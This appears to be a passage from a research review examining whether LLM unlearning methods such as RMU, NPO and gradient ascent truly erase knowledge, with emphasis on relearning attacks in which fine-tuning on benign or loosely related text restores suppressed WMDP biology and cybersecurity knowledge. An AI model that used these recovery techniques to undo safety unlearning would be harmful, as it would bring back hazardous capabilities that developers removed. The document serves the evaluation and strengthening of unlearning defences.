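Zephyr with RMU on WMDP is a much clearer test because the model had very little general damage to repair. Its perplexity rose only from 7.90 to 8.49, and it was the one combination in which neither MMLU nor MT-Bench dropped noticeably. Yet fine-tuning on web text raised its WMDP biology score from 14.6% to 65.7%. Across all the models, perplexity rose by between 7% and about 270 million-fold, and recovery is nearly complete at both extremes. If repair were the main cause of recovery, the least damaged models should have regained the least.

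In the ten-example experiment, biology scores rose by 23 to 32 points, while MMLU scores changed by less than two. The NPO and DPO models had lost six to eight points on MMLU during their training, so they had some general damage. Fine-tuning on ten examples restored most of the lost biology performance but left most of that damage in place.

The RMU result fits the definition of suppression, even if it can also be called a repair. RMU scrambles activations on hazardous text and training unscrambles them, but the fault is confined to the forgotten subject and the knowledge remains intact. The repair explanation is an objection only where the damage extends beyond that subject.

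Such damage can also make unlearning look more successful than it was. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. With the method that best resisted recovery, the WMDP biology score rose no higher than 36%, but the model's MT-Bench score had fallen from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10, and it often struggled to write fluently. Low scores from such a model are weak evidence about what its weights contain. For this reason, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) does not count a model as robustly unlearned if its general usefulness has collapsed.

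At the other extreme, one of the eight methods cut WMDP biology from 70% to 31% while keeping all three of Che and colleagues' tests of general ability within about a point of the original. Their strongest intervention on the model's weights or activations brought WMDP biology back to 64%. Repair of general damage can hardly explain that recovery, since general ability had barely changed. But the interventions included training on biology papers, so the result doesn't show what unrelated text can do.

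### News the model was supposed to forget

Repair and unlocking are harder to separate in an experiment from *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025). The experiment uses MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles that appeared after the release of the language model Llama-2. The articles are split at random into a forget set and a retain set. The benchmark supplies a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 fine-tuned on both sets and a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. The second model serves as the retrained reference that studies of hazardous knowledge lack.

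Klochkov's unlearning method keeps a slowly moving average of the model's past versions, the "mean teacher", and penalises the model for departing from the teacher's predictions on ordinary web text. For each token of an article to be forgotten, the loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the correct token. This loss changes the model a lot while p is close to 1 and hardly at all once p is near 0, so it avoids the runaway updates of plain gradient ascent.

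At first the method seemed to remove knowledge of the forgotten articles while mostly preserving knowledge of the retained ones. But MMLU accuracy had also fallen, and Klochkov suspected that the model had become worse at answering questions in general. To restore that skill, he fine-tuned it on a public set of instructions and responses that was unlikely to overlap with the news articles. In the table, the news scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the model's output matches the reference text.

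| Measure | Original | Never trained on the forget set | After unlearning | After instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about forgotten articles | 64.2 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Questions about retained articles | 55.2 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| Word-for-word recall of forgotten articles | 56.3 | 21.8 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| MMLU accuracy | 40.0% | not reported | 33.2% | 40.8% |

Some repair clearly took place, since the MMLU score returned to its original level. Klochkov nevertheless argues that the news must have stayed in the weights, and the results on the retained articles support this. These articles come from the same source as the forgotten ones and were tested with the same kind of questions, so a general loss of question-answering skill should have lowered both scores. Unlearning instead lowered the score by 24 points on the forgotten articles and by fewer than 4 on the retained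 ones. Most of the loss was therefore specific to the forgotten news, and training on the instruction data reversed about three-quarters of it.

Word-for-word recall barely changed and stayed below the level of the model that had never trained on the forget set. Perhaps unlearning erased the wording and only suppressed the facts. The instruction data may also have failed to restore recall because it trains a model to answer questions rather than continue a news article.

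The evidence has two weaknesses. First, Klochkov did not train the reference model on the instruction data, and practice at answering might have brought its answers closer to the expected ones too. Second, he says the tested model came from the longer of two unlearning runs, but its starting scores match those of the shorter run. The longer run had lowered the score for knowledge of the forgotten articles to 24.8 and MMLU accuracy to 19.5%, which is below chance. If the tested model came from the shorter run, the experiment does not show whether the more thorough unlearning can be reversed.

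### Controls for repair

The easiest way to check for repair is to test the model on other subjects before and after the training, as Łucki and colleagues did with MMLU. This can miss damage that affects some kinds of question more than others. In Klochkov's model, for example, MMLU scores fell more than scores on questions about the retained news.

A second control is to train the original model, which has nothing to recover, on the same data to show what the data itself adds. Wang and colleagues ran this control, and Finke and colleagues ran an equivalent one for their password-locked model.

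Neither of these shows how much of the initial loss came from general damage. Researchers could estimate this by damaging the original model's language ability to the same degree in another way, such as gradient ascent on text unrelated to biology. The drop in its biology score would indicate how much of the unlearned model's loss general damage could explain, and training it on web text would show how quickly a model recovers from general damage alone. None of the studies described here ran this comparison.

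The most informative control is a model retrained without the forgotten content and then given the same fine-tuning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) states that, ideally, harmless fine-tuning should not bring back the forgotten content in a language model that never trained on it. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes earlier work on image models in which most unlearned models recovered the forgotten content after fine-tuning, but the retrained model did not.

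Its own experiments, on systems that represent a network of facts as points in a mathematical space, gave a less clear result, because the retrained model also recovered, although it had never seen the missing facts. Some recovery can therefore occur with nothing hidden in the weights, so the proper measure is how far the unlearned model outperforms the retrained one after both receive the same further training. Klochkov's 58.1 should then be compared with the score of a reference model that was also trained on the instruction data, not with the 33.1 the reference model scored without that data.

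*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased single logical clauses from small networks, fine-tuned the networks on unrelated clauses, and measured what share of the change in the weights ran along the line of the original erasure. The share was close to 1 in every condition, which means fine-tuning had largely reversed the erasure. Random disturbance of the weights would not have done that, so it can't explain the recovery. Fine-tuning could still have worked by repairing general damage, because reversing the erasure would undo that damage along with the suppression. The networks are also so small that the result may not carry over to language models.

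### Where Wikipedia text fell short

The main contrary result is in an appendix to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a different problem. They found that unlearned models often fail harmless questions that contain a single term from the forget set, such as the name of a virus among the wrong options. To fix this, they add small random noise to the model's activations on retain-set text during unlearning.

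They also tested whether their models would recover after further training. They had applied nine unlearning methods, all variants or close relatives of RMU, NPO or DPO. The unlearned versions of Zephyr scored between 26.5% and 29.4% on WMDP biology, compared with 64.5% for the original. After fine-tuning on Wikitext, the models remained "substantially below" the original in both biology and cybersecurity. The versions with added noise generally recovered more than those without.

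This result seems to contradict Łucki and colleagues, since the base model, questions and training settings were largely the same, but the data differed. The ten examples that worked so well came from general biology papers, which are much closer to the test than assorted Wikipedia articles are. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, likewise found that recovery is stronger when the new data overlaps more with the unlearned data.

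Overlap does not explain why OpenWebText, also a general collection, restored nearly everything in Doshi and Stickland's models. It may also matter that Dang and colleagues had already used Wikitext as the retain set. During unlearning, their models had learned to behave normally on that text while suppressing biology, so more training on it would probably change them little. Doshi and Stickland also used Wikitext as the retain set for WMDP, but they used new text for the recovery.

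Like Dang and colleagues, Che and colleagues used Wikitext for both purposes. When they grouped their tests by pattern of success across models, training on Wikitext was grouped with the weaker tests and separately from training on biology papers.

Reuse of the retain set cannot be the whole explanation either. Łucki and colleagues' NPO and DPO models recovered after training on questions from retain material already used in their unlearning. Those questions resembled the test in topic and format, which may have made up for the reuse. Dang and colleagues did not try training their models on OpenWebText, which would help separate the two factors.

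The weak recovery does not mean that these methods had erased the knowledge, since removing an internal direction from the models' activations raised their biology scores to between 46% and 62%. Fine-tuning on text from the cybersecurity forget set also led to recovery in biology. In these models, text from another suppressed subject seems to have produced a recovery that neutral text could not, as would happen if the two subjects shared a suppression mechanism. However, the cybersecurity text came from GitHub, so it differs from Wikipedia articles in other ways besides having been suppressed.

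## Could the training have taught the model the missing answers?

In the best-controlled experiments, the training probably did not teach the missing answers. Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on facts chosen not to help them guess the test answers. On knowledge from pretraining (the long initial training on text), the models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. A model that had never known the test answers gained almost nothing from such training, but this was tested only with invented birthdays. With real-world knowledge, a model might have worked out some of the answers from related facts it had kept.

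### The argument against teaching

The argument has three premises:

1. Unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on certain questions, and further training raised it again to well above chance.
2. Neither the training data nor the wording of the questions gave the answers away.
3. A model can draw on only three sources: the training data, the question, and the weights it had before the training.

It follows that the weights still held information about the answers after unlearning.

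Only the second premise is open to dispute, since test scores settle the first and the third is true almost by definition. Researchers often defend the second by pointing to the subject matter of the training data, as Klochkov did with his instruction data. This defense is reasonable but not conclusive, because data can help a model without containing the answers. It can teach a habit that works on the test, such as choosing the most detailed option, or prompt the model to combine other things it knows. A proper test of the premise needs facts that give no information about one another, and a model that never learned them.

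### What erasure would mean

Deeb and Roger use a strict definition of erasure, which they illustrate with the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 and every document in the training data gave that year. After unlearning, a model trained on those documents should be indistinguishable from one trained on the real ones. The weights may differ from run to run, but not in any way that depends on the year.

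They write this condition as

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ is the model's weights after its original training, U is the unlearning process and Y is the correct answer, treated as a random quantity that could have been 1948 or 1949. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is one bit. The unlearned weights can then carry anything from zero bits, which is erasure, to one bit, which settles the answer.

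Directly measuring how much information the weights hold about the answers would require training many models on alternative histories. Accuracy can instead give a minimum. If someone answers such two-way questions using only the weights and is right 90% of the time, the weights must supply at least 0.53 bits per question. Low accuracy doesn't give a maximum, because the examiner may have failed to extract information the weights contain.

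The definition works only for answers that are practically impossible to guess. A model that hasn't learned when a health organisation was founded can still rule out a date a million years ago, so its weights contain some information about the founding date. The choice between 1948 and 1949 avoids this problem.

### Retraining on half-forgotten company

The test uses facts that the model knows and that are independent, meaning that no one could guess any of them from the others and the rest of the training data. The researchers randomly split the facts into two sets, T and V. They apply unlearning to both sets, retrain the model on T and test it on V. They call this procedure retraining on T, or RTT.

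Unlearning both sets of facts gives the retraining something to undo. Because the sets are independent, researchers can retrain the model on hundreds of facts, several times over, without revealing the test answers. If they trained on the same facts they tested, they would have to keep the training short, because they couldn't easily tell fast recovery from fast learning.

Deeb and Roger assembled four sets of questions.

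| Question set | Content | Where the model learned it | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Subjects sorted into ten categories | Pretraining | Five of the categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning, just before the experiment | Some MMLU categories |

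The researchers filtered WMDP heavily because some of its questions rely on the same piece of information. For example, the original set has two nearly identical questions about one program in a 2014 Jeep. They removed such pairs, along with questions that test a skill, and kept 785 of the 3,260 questions.

In each experiment, T contained 628 questions and V contained 157. The researchers mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answer. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Random incorrect answer trains the model on statements that assert each wrong option. For the main results, they set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

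The researchers unlearned plain statements, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975", but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so an unlearning method that disturbed only the model's handling of one format would not have been enough. They retrained the model for six passes over T at each of six learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. The reported score is the best of these on V, averaged over two choices of V. Selecting the best score on V inflates the result a little, and the margin of error from the number of questions is up to 5.5 points.

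### How much came back

Gradient difference and RMU clearly lowered accuracy, and random incorrect answer lowered it less. On all three sets of pretrained knowledge, retraining on T then brought accuracy on V close to its original level. The researchers express the result as a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

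For pretrained knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Stronger unlearning made little difference. On Years, the researchers increased the strength of RMU until the model scored only 25% on the retain set, the level of guessing, and retraining on T still restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates. They also tested a model that its developers had trained specifically to resist fine-tuning. When they searched a wider range of learning rates, fine-tuning recovered as much accuracy as it did with the original model.

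The MMLU version comes closest to testing whether training on one subject restores another, because T and V come from different categories. But the model had also unlearned the categories in T. The researchers did not try to recover the fifth category by training on the five that the model had kept, so this experiment doesn't show that training on an unaffected subject brings back a forgotten one.

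Later papers sometimes omit that the model had also unlearned the text used to retrain it. For example, Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, write only that attackers recovered unlearned facts by training on a "completely independent" set, and elsewhere call the training text "unrelated". Their own experiments do follow the original design. A reader who knew only their summary would think the attackers had trained the model on web text, which would be weaker evidence for a shared suppression mechanism.

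The ratio also makes recovery look more complete than it is, because it ignores guessing. If, for example, the original model scored 60% after retraining and the unlearned model scored 53%, the recovery rate would be 53/60, or 88%. But guessing on four-option questions would give 25%, so the original model would be 35 points above chance and the unlearned model 28, which is a recovery of only 80%. An unlearned model that guessed every answer would still have a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%.

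The ratio also doesn't show how far accuracy had fallen before retraining. A method that barely lowers accuracy gets a high recovery rate even if retraining does nothing, which is a concern for the random incorrect answer method. The ratio does control for much of any gain from practice with multiple-choice questions, because the original model gets the same training.

### Models that could not have remembered

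To test directly whether the training could teach the missing answers, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the random birthdays, trained it on the ones in T and tested it on those in V. The highest accuracy they could get was 31.2%.

That score is six points above chance, but it probably overstates what the model learned. With 157 questions, luck alone typically moves a guesser's score by three or four points, and the researchers were looking for the best result among many. Practice with the format, familiarity with this kind of question and any hidden pattern in the names together account for a few points at most.

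In the birthday experiment, retraining on T after RMU brought back most of the model's accuracy on birthdays in V. The birthdays were random, so the model could not have inferred those in V from those in T. The control also shows that the training did not teach them, so RMU must have left them in the weights.

The other three sets have no such control, since every available model has already been trained on text about 20th-century history, and we can't assume they would pass one. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, using TOFU, a popular set of facts about 200 invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions from it and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 is a small model released before TOFU existed, so its original training data could not have covered these authors. Even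 so, its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly.

Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to accidental patterns in the benchmark. Part of the rise might have a simpler cause. The benchmark has ten questions about each author, so unless the split kept each author's questions together, the model may have been trained on some and tested on others. Either way, facts that look independent may not be, and the only way to find out is to repeat the experiment with a model that never knew them.

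WMDP has a related weakness, because the wording of some questions gives the answer away. Sondej and Yang examined 28 cybersecurity questions after recovery training. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which accuracy had risen, and in 14% of the other seven. Training on T could teach a model to prefer long, specific options, which would improve its accuracy on V without recovering any knowledge. However, the sample is small, and this preference would not help on Years and Random Birthdays, where every option is a year.

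A newer experiment comes close to supplying the missing control for the Years dataset. If training on T taught the model the answers to V, it should do so whichever method was used to unlearn them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with RMU and several newer methods. The table compares RMU with one of the newer methods, which confines its changes more narrowly to the facts being forgotten.

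| Accuracy on | Original | After RMU | Then retrained on T | After newer method | Then retrained on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Retraining raised accuracy on Years by 31 points after RMU and by five points after the newer method. General damage to the second model can't explain the difference, because that model still scored 63.8% on MMLU, against 65.1% for the original. So retraining on the dates in T does not by itself teach a model the dates in V.

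One loophole remains, because a method designed to resist recovery may also make it hard for the model to learn those facts again. Training the model directly on V would show whether it can still learn them.

The table also shows that the RMU model recovered less on WMDP biology than the 88% figure would suggest. It regained 78% of the original model's accuracy, or 64% of that model's margin above chance. The comparison is not exact, because Xiao and colleagues did not retrain the original model and used a smaller selection of questions.

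### Rebuilding an answer from what is left

Even if T contains no clues to V, other facts stored in the model may provide them. This is the most serious version of the teaching explanation that the controls don't rule out. Suppose unlearning removed the year in which Juan Carlos became king, but left the facts that Franco died in November 1975 and that Juan Carlos succeeded him within days. At first the model still avoids "1975", because unlearning trained it to give that answer a low probability. Retraining on other events then gets it to produce dates again, and it infers the year from the two remaining facts rather than retrieving a stored answer.

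A commenter on Roger's (2024) post *The case for unlearning that removes information*, which summarises the paper, raised a similar possibility. If a "magical scalpel" cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model, the commenter wrote, it might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole that a little training on related material could fill. The reply was that this would not be very reassuring, because anyone misusing the model could fill the hole too.

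If the shape of the hole left by unlearning depends on the correct answer, then under the mutual-information definition the weights still contain information about that answer, and unlearning did not erase it. If the shape doesn't depend on the answer, training on independent facts can fill the hole correctly only by luck. Reconstruction is therefore a separate explanation only where the answer follows from other facts that the model kept.

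If a model infers an answer from other things it knows, recovering that answer doesn't show that a lock was holding it back. This is still no defence of the unlearning methods, because the definition counts an answer as present even when the weights determine it only indirectly.

Unlearning does seem to leave behind facts from which a model could work out the missing answers. *Behemoth* (2026), a study of models trained on synthetic data, describes earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who taught models deeply related facts. They found that various unlearning methods either left implied facts in place or destroyed unrelated information. The forget sets in the main experiment were also small, and unlearning statements based on 157 questions about a subject leaves much of the subject untouched.

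How plausible reconstruction is depends on the questions:

- **MMLU** is the most exposed. One of its questions asks whether the resistance in a particular circuit of a wattmeter, an instrument for measuring electrical power, should be high or low. A model that understands such instruments can work that out.
- **WMDP-Deduped** is also exposed. The filtering removed questions that overlap with one another, but it did not remove everything else the model knows about biology or computer security.
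- **Years** offers partial protection. The options for Juan Carlos are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, so a rough sense of the period is not enough, though a closely connected event might be.
- **Random Birthdays** rules reconstruction out. No other knowledge bears on when an invented person was born.

If reconstruction explained most of the recovery, recovery should be strongest on MMLU and clearly weaker on Years. Deeb and Roger found similar recovery on both, so reconstruction is unlikely to be the main explanation, although it may well account for some of the MMLU and WMDP answers.

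*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) offers similar evidence from ordinary fine-tuning, without any unlearning. It reports on models trained to match biological terms with their identifiers in standard catalogues. For terms left out of the training, the best predictor of improvement was latent knowledge, which the model already held but did not reliably show. The identifiers are largely arbitrary codes, so they are hard to infer from one another. Among 43 pairs that the model had matched correctly from the start, it was much more likely to lose those left out of the training than those included. Training on some facts therefore does not automatically improve a model's knowledge of related facts, and can damage it.

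### Birthdays that stayed forgotten

The birthdays were also the main exception to the recovery result. They were recoverable only after unlearning with RMU. After gradient difference or random incorrect answer, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so hardly any were recovered.

In the first version of the paper, retraining did recover the information, but the dataset accidentally included a few names more than once, with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers corrected the dataset, and most of the recovery disappeared for these two methods. They do not explain why a few repeated names mattered so much.

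Gradient difference and random incorrect answer may really have erased the birthdays, because fine-tuning had added them only superficially. Deeb and Roger lean towards this view. If a model has just learned a fact by fine-tuning, unlearning may only need to push the weights back to where they were before. For a fact learned in pretraining, there is no such earlier state nearby. RMU scrambles activations instead of pushing the weights back, which would explain why it left the birthdays in place.

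Later work supports the distinction. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied NPO to two models that handle images and text. Accuracy on invented people and landmarks, which the models had learned by fine-tuning, collapsed within the first pass over the data, while accuracy on real ones declined much more slowly. However, in both this comparison and the one between birthdays and historical dates, the facts differed in more than how the models had learned them. The fine-tuned facts were also invented and had few connections to anything else the models knew.

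*Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko et al., 2026) comes closer to separating the two because it uses real facts from Wikidata, a public database. Fine-tuning a model on the facts before unlearning them made forgetting smoother and preserved more of the model's other knowledge. Unlearning directly from the pretrained model was unstable and prone to relearning. The training stage therefore seems to matter even when the facts are real.

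Alternatively, the randomness of the birthdays may matter. In the discussion of Roger's post, one reader suggested that a model has to memorise each birthday in isolation, which makes it easier to remove and leaves no connection through which training on T could restore V. Someone replied that exact historical dates are also fairly isolated. If so, the reader's explanation implies that recovery on Years should have fallen between recovery on the birthdays and on MMLU. Instead it was about as high as on MMLU.

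The reconstruction explanation would also predict the exception, because recovery failed on the birthdays, the one set where the model had nothing from which to rebuild the answers. The strong recovery on Years also counts against this explanation, as does the recovery of birthdays after RMU, since the model could not have inferred them. But for gradient difference and random incorrect answer, the birthdays give no independent proof that the methods only suppress knowledge. The evidence for that comes from the pretrained sets, where some reconstruction is possible.

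Finally, the model may have retained the birthdays but suppressed them in ways too specific for training on T to reverse. However, the researchers did recover birthdays from a model they had built to hide them separately for each person. Yang and Yeung's tests with reworded questions also showed that not all invented facts disappear so easily.

Researchers could find out which difference matters by scattering random birthdays through a model's pretraining data and then running the same test. If the birthdays came back after gradient difference, fine-tuning would explain why birthdays had been easy to remove, and the model could not have recovered them by reconstruction.

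## How unrelated is the training data?

Training data described as unrelated often resembles the missing answers in topic or wording, or matches the format of the test, even when it contains no information about those answers. These similarities affect how much a model recovers. In 2026 experiments on invented authors, fine-tuning on questions worded like the forgotten ones but about other people brought back up to 80% of the forgotten names. Fine-tuning on differently worded questions about the same people brought back none. In that setting, unlearning seems to have mainly suppressed a way of phrasing the answer. Other results suggest that topic matters too.

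Suppose a model has unlearned the sentence "The novelist Ada Brandt was born in Lyon". A paragraph about her prose style shares the sentence's topic, and a sentence giving someone else's birthplace shares its form. A four-option chemistry quiz shares neither, but it has the same format as the test if the test also gives four options for Brandt's birthplace. None of this material reveals where she was born, so all of it would count as independent in Deeb and Roger's sense.

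### Loosely related text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for training data that was related to the forgotten material but didn't contain it. An earlier study had retrained a model on three Harry Potter novels, which contained direct answers to some of the test questions.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it had memorised them, then applied unlearning to the same text. They then retrained the model on general facts about the three main characters, written by GPT-4 and containing nothing from the excerpt. When given the first halves of fifteen 80-word passages to complete, the model reproduced much more of the original text than before the retraining, especially when the unlearning method had been gradient ascent or NPO.

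In a second experiment, on TOFU's invented authors, they checked whether the retraining data itself taught the model the missing facts. They trained Phi-1.5 on the whole set and then applied gradient ascent to the material on ten authors. The retraining data named one book by each author, and the test asked for the others. For one author, the model answered "Le Petit Sultan" before unlearning, "Tensor Law" after it, and "Le Petit Sultan" again after 30 steps of retraining. By 48 steps it was inventing a title modelled on the one in the prompt. After retraining, the unlearned model recovered titles for up to 40% of the test, while a copy of Phi-1.5 that had seen only the retraining data recovered none. But the retraining data came from the forget set, so it shared both the topic and the wording of the missing facts, and we can't tell from this result which of the two mattered.

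Hu and colleagues attribute recovery to associations between words. Most unlearning methods lower the probability of each word given the words before it but don't break these associations, so a model that regains the first part of a forgotten text may go on to produce the rest.

They tested this with lists of common English names. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise the lists and then to unlearn those made up of male names, in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred. They then retrained it on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony". "Mark" became more likely to follow "Anthony", although it never appeared in the retraining data. The more often the pair had occurred in the original data, the more often retraining restored it. After 17 steps, the pair returned in every test if it had occurred seven times, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and in none if it had occurred once.

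The researchers then varied the retraining text:

| Retraining text | Tests in which "Anthony Mark" returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending with "Anthony" | 100% |
| English female names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending with "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

The cue word had little effect in a Japanese setting, where it worked no better than gibberish. Female names, which resemble the forgotten lists but don't contain the cue word, worked somewhat better.

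A similar comparison on WMDP separates topic from wording more cleanly. After gradient ascent, a model scored 24.7% on the multiple-choice questions, about the level of guessing. Retraining on relevant background text raised the score to 47.8% when the text was in English and 43.8% when it was in German. Retraining on gibberish left it at 25.1%. Switching to German keeps the topic but changes almost all of the wording, although some technical terms look alike in both languages. The small difference between the English and German scores is therefore good evidence that topic can drive recovery without much help from wording. However, the test had no control model that lacked the knowledge.

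### Three levels of relevance

*BLUR*, from the same group, turned this comparison into a benchmark. It supplies closely related text, loosely related text and filler for each of three unlearning tasks. For the task of forgetting Harry Potter, these are paragraphs about the character, text about wizards and magic in general, and twenty paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text. For WMDP, the loosely related text is college biology. For RWKU, a set of questions about 200 famous people, the closely related text covers films and celebrities, and the loosely related text covers car brands. The researchers left out TOFU because its facts are all invented, which makes levels of relevance hard to define.

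They scored each answer by finding the longest sequence of words it shared, in order, with the original model's answer, and dividing by the length of the original answer. A score of 1 would mean that the answer contained every word of the original in order. SCRUB, one of the three unlearning methods, alternates between moving the model away from its original predictions on the forget set and back toward them on the retain set.

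| Task | Method | After unlearning | Closely related text | Loosely related text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| | NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| | SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| | NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| | SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| RWKU | Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
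| | NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| | SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that retraining on text closer to the hidden topic restores more knowledge, and the scores on Harry Potter and WMDP always follow that order. The RWKU results fit this conclusion less well. Text about car brands restored nearly as much knowledge of famous people as text about celebrities did, and slightly more with NPO. The paper also states that retraining always improved the score, even with irrelevant text, but in its own figures, filler lowered the score in all three RWKU models.

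This score counts any shared words, including common ones, so a model that has merely become fluent again will gain something. That is a concern for WMDP, where the model produced badly garbled text after gradient ascent. Restored fluency may also explain some of filler's apparent effect. Among the Harry Potter models, those from gradient ascent and NPO were still nearly fluent and gained almost nothing from filler, while the SCRUB model was garbled and gained a lot. But fluency doesn't explain everything, since the RWKU model from SCRUB was also garbled and filler made its answers worse.

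### Topic or number of steps?

*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, published by a Yonsei University team in February 2026, argues that BLUR's comparison did not separate the effect of topic from the effect of the amount of training. BLUR trained each model for a fixed number of passes over datasets of different sizes, so larger datasets produced more weight updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the ranking of the datasets depended on when the researchers measured it. For example, on WMDP with NPO, general biology text had produced more recovery than the closely related text after two steps.

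The team repeated the comparison with gradient ascent and NPO, giving every dataset in a task the same number of steps: 30 for Harry Potter, nine for WMDP and four for RWKU. They scored the model at each step and reported the best result. Closely related text lost most of its advantage. Loosely related text often did nearly as well, and on Harry Potter even "Lorem ipsum" did about as well as either.

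This undermines BLUR's ranking, although taking the best of many steps raises every score and can hide real differences between datasets if the peaks are partly noise. The equal result for filler also applies only to the Harry Potter task. Still, if pseudo-Latin can restore as much ability as a page about Harry Potter, topic is unlikely to be the main cause of recovery in that task.

The Yonsei team proposes that the cause is similarity of form. They measure it by counting the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sentence into the other, d, and scaling by the length of the longer sentence:

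similarity(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Identical sentences score 1. "Cat" and "cart" differ by one insertion and the longer word has four letters, so they score 0.75. To compare two datasets, the team averages the score over all pairs of sentences.

On Harry Potter, the three kinds of text are almost equally similar to the forgotten material (0.189 for closely related text, 0.177 for loosely related text and 0.182 for filler). The team thinks this is why they performed alike. But the figures for all three tasks are very low, ranging only from 0.177 to 0.225, and in the team's main experiment a dataset with a similarity of 0.235 restored nothing. Low similarity can therefore accompany recovery in one experiment and failure in another, so similarity alone can't explain the BLUR results.

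### The same people or the same wording

The main experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* is designed to separate topic from form. The team started with a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned all of TOFU, which has 20 questions and answers on each author, and applied unlearning to the material on ten authors. The test questions asked for these authors' full names. They typically began "What is the full name of" and then identified the author by details such as a birthplace and date of birth.

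They then retrained the model on one of two datasets:

- **Same people, other wording.** This set contained the remaining questions about the forgotten authors, covering their birthplaces, genres, awards and so on. Its similarity to the test material was 0.2349.
- **Other people, same wording.** This set contained questions asking for the full names of authors the model had been meant to keep. Its similarity was 0.4513.

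An answer counted as correct only if it included the author's exact full name. The table shows the share of correct answers in the run the paper reports in most detail.

| Retraining steps | Same people, other wording | Other people, same wording |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The first column is surprising because that dataset contains the missing names. One entry pairs the question of where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born with the answer, Kuwait City. Yet a model trained on such entries still could not name the author born in Kuwait City. The second dataset contains none of the names, and the model had already trained on it before unlearning.

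Same-form data also did better with all three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB), in a smaller model (Phi-1.5), and when the researchers retrained all the weights instead of a small added set. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, but same-form data could restore them completely. Two other measures of form, one based on part-of-speech sequences and one on grammatical structure, separated the datasets even more clearly.

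As a control that most studies lack, the team also took a model trained on TOFU without the ten authors and retrained it on each dataset. It produced no forgotten names at any step with either dataset. The same-form data therefore didn't teach the names, and practice with the question format didn't let the model guess them, so the unlearned model must still have held them.

With only ten authors, each name changes the result by about ten percentage points, so the exact percentages mean little. But the difference between zero and seven or eight names is too large to attribute to chance.

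The questions about the same people were part of the forget set, so the model had unlearned them too, while the questions about other people came from material it was meant to keep. The reasoning behind cross-subject tests implies that training on the unlearned questions should have weakened the suppression more. Instead, it did not restore the names, while training on the questions about other people restored most of them.

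### How wording could act as a lock

The team's explanation depends on how a model writes an answer, one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. They divide each answer into a template, the phrasing that recurs from answer to answer, and a keyword, the name itself. In "The full name of the author is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", everything before the name is template. Their account then runs as follows:

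1. The forget-set questions about names nearly all have the same form, and the answers repeat much of the wording of the questions.
2. Unlearning pushes down the probability of every token in these answers. Because the template recurs, the updates from different examples reinforce one another there, and the template loses more probability than the names.
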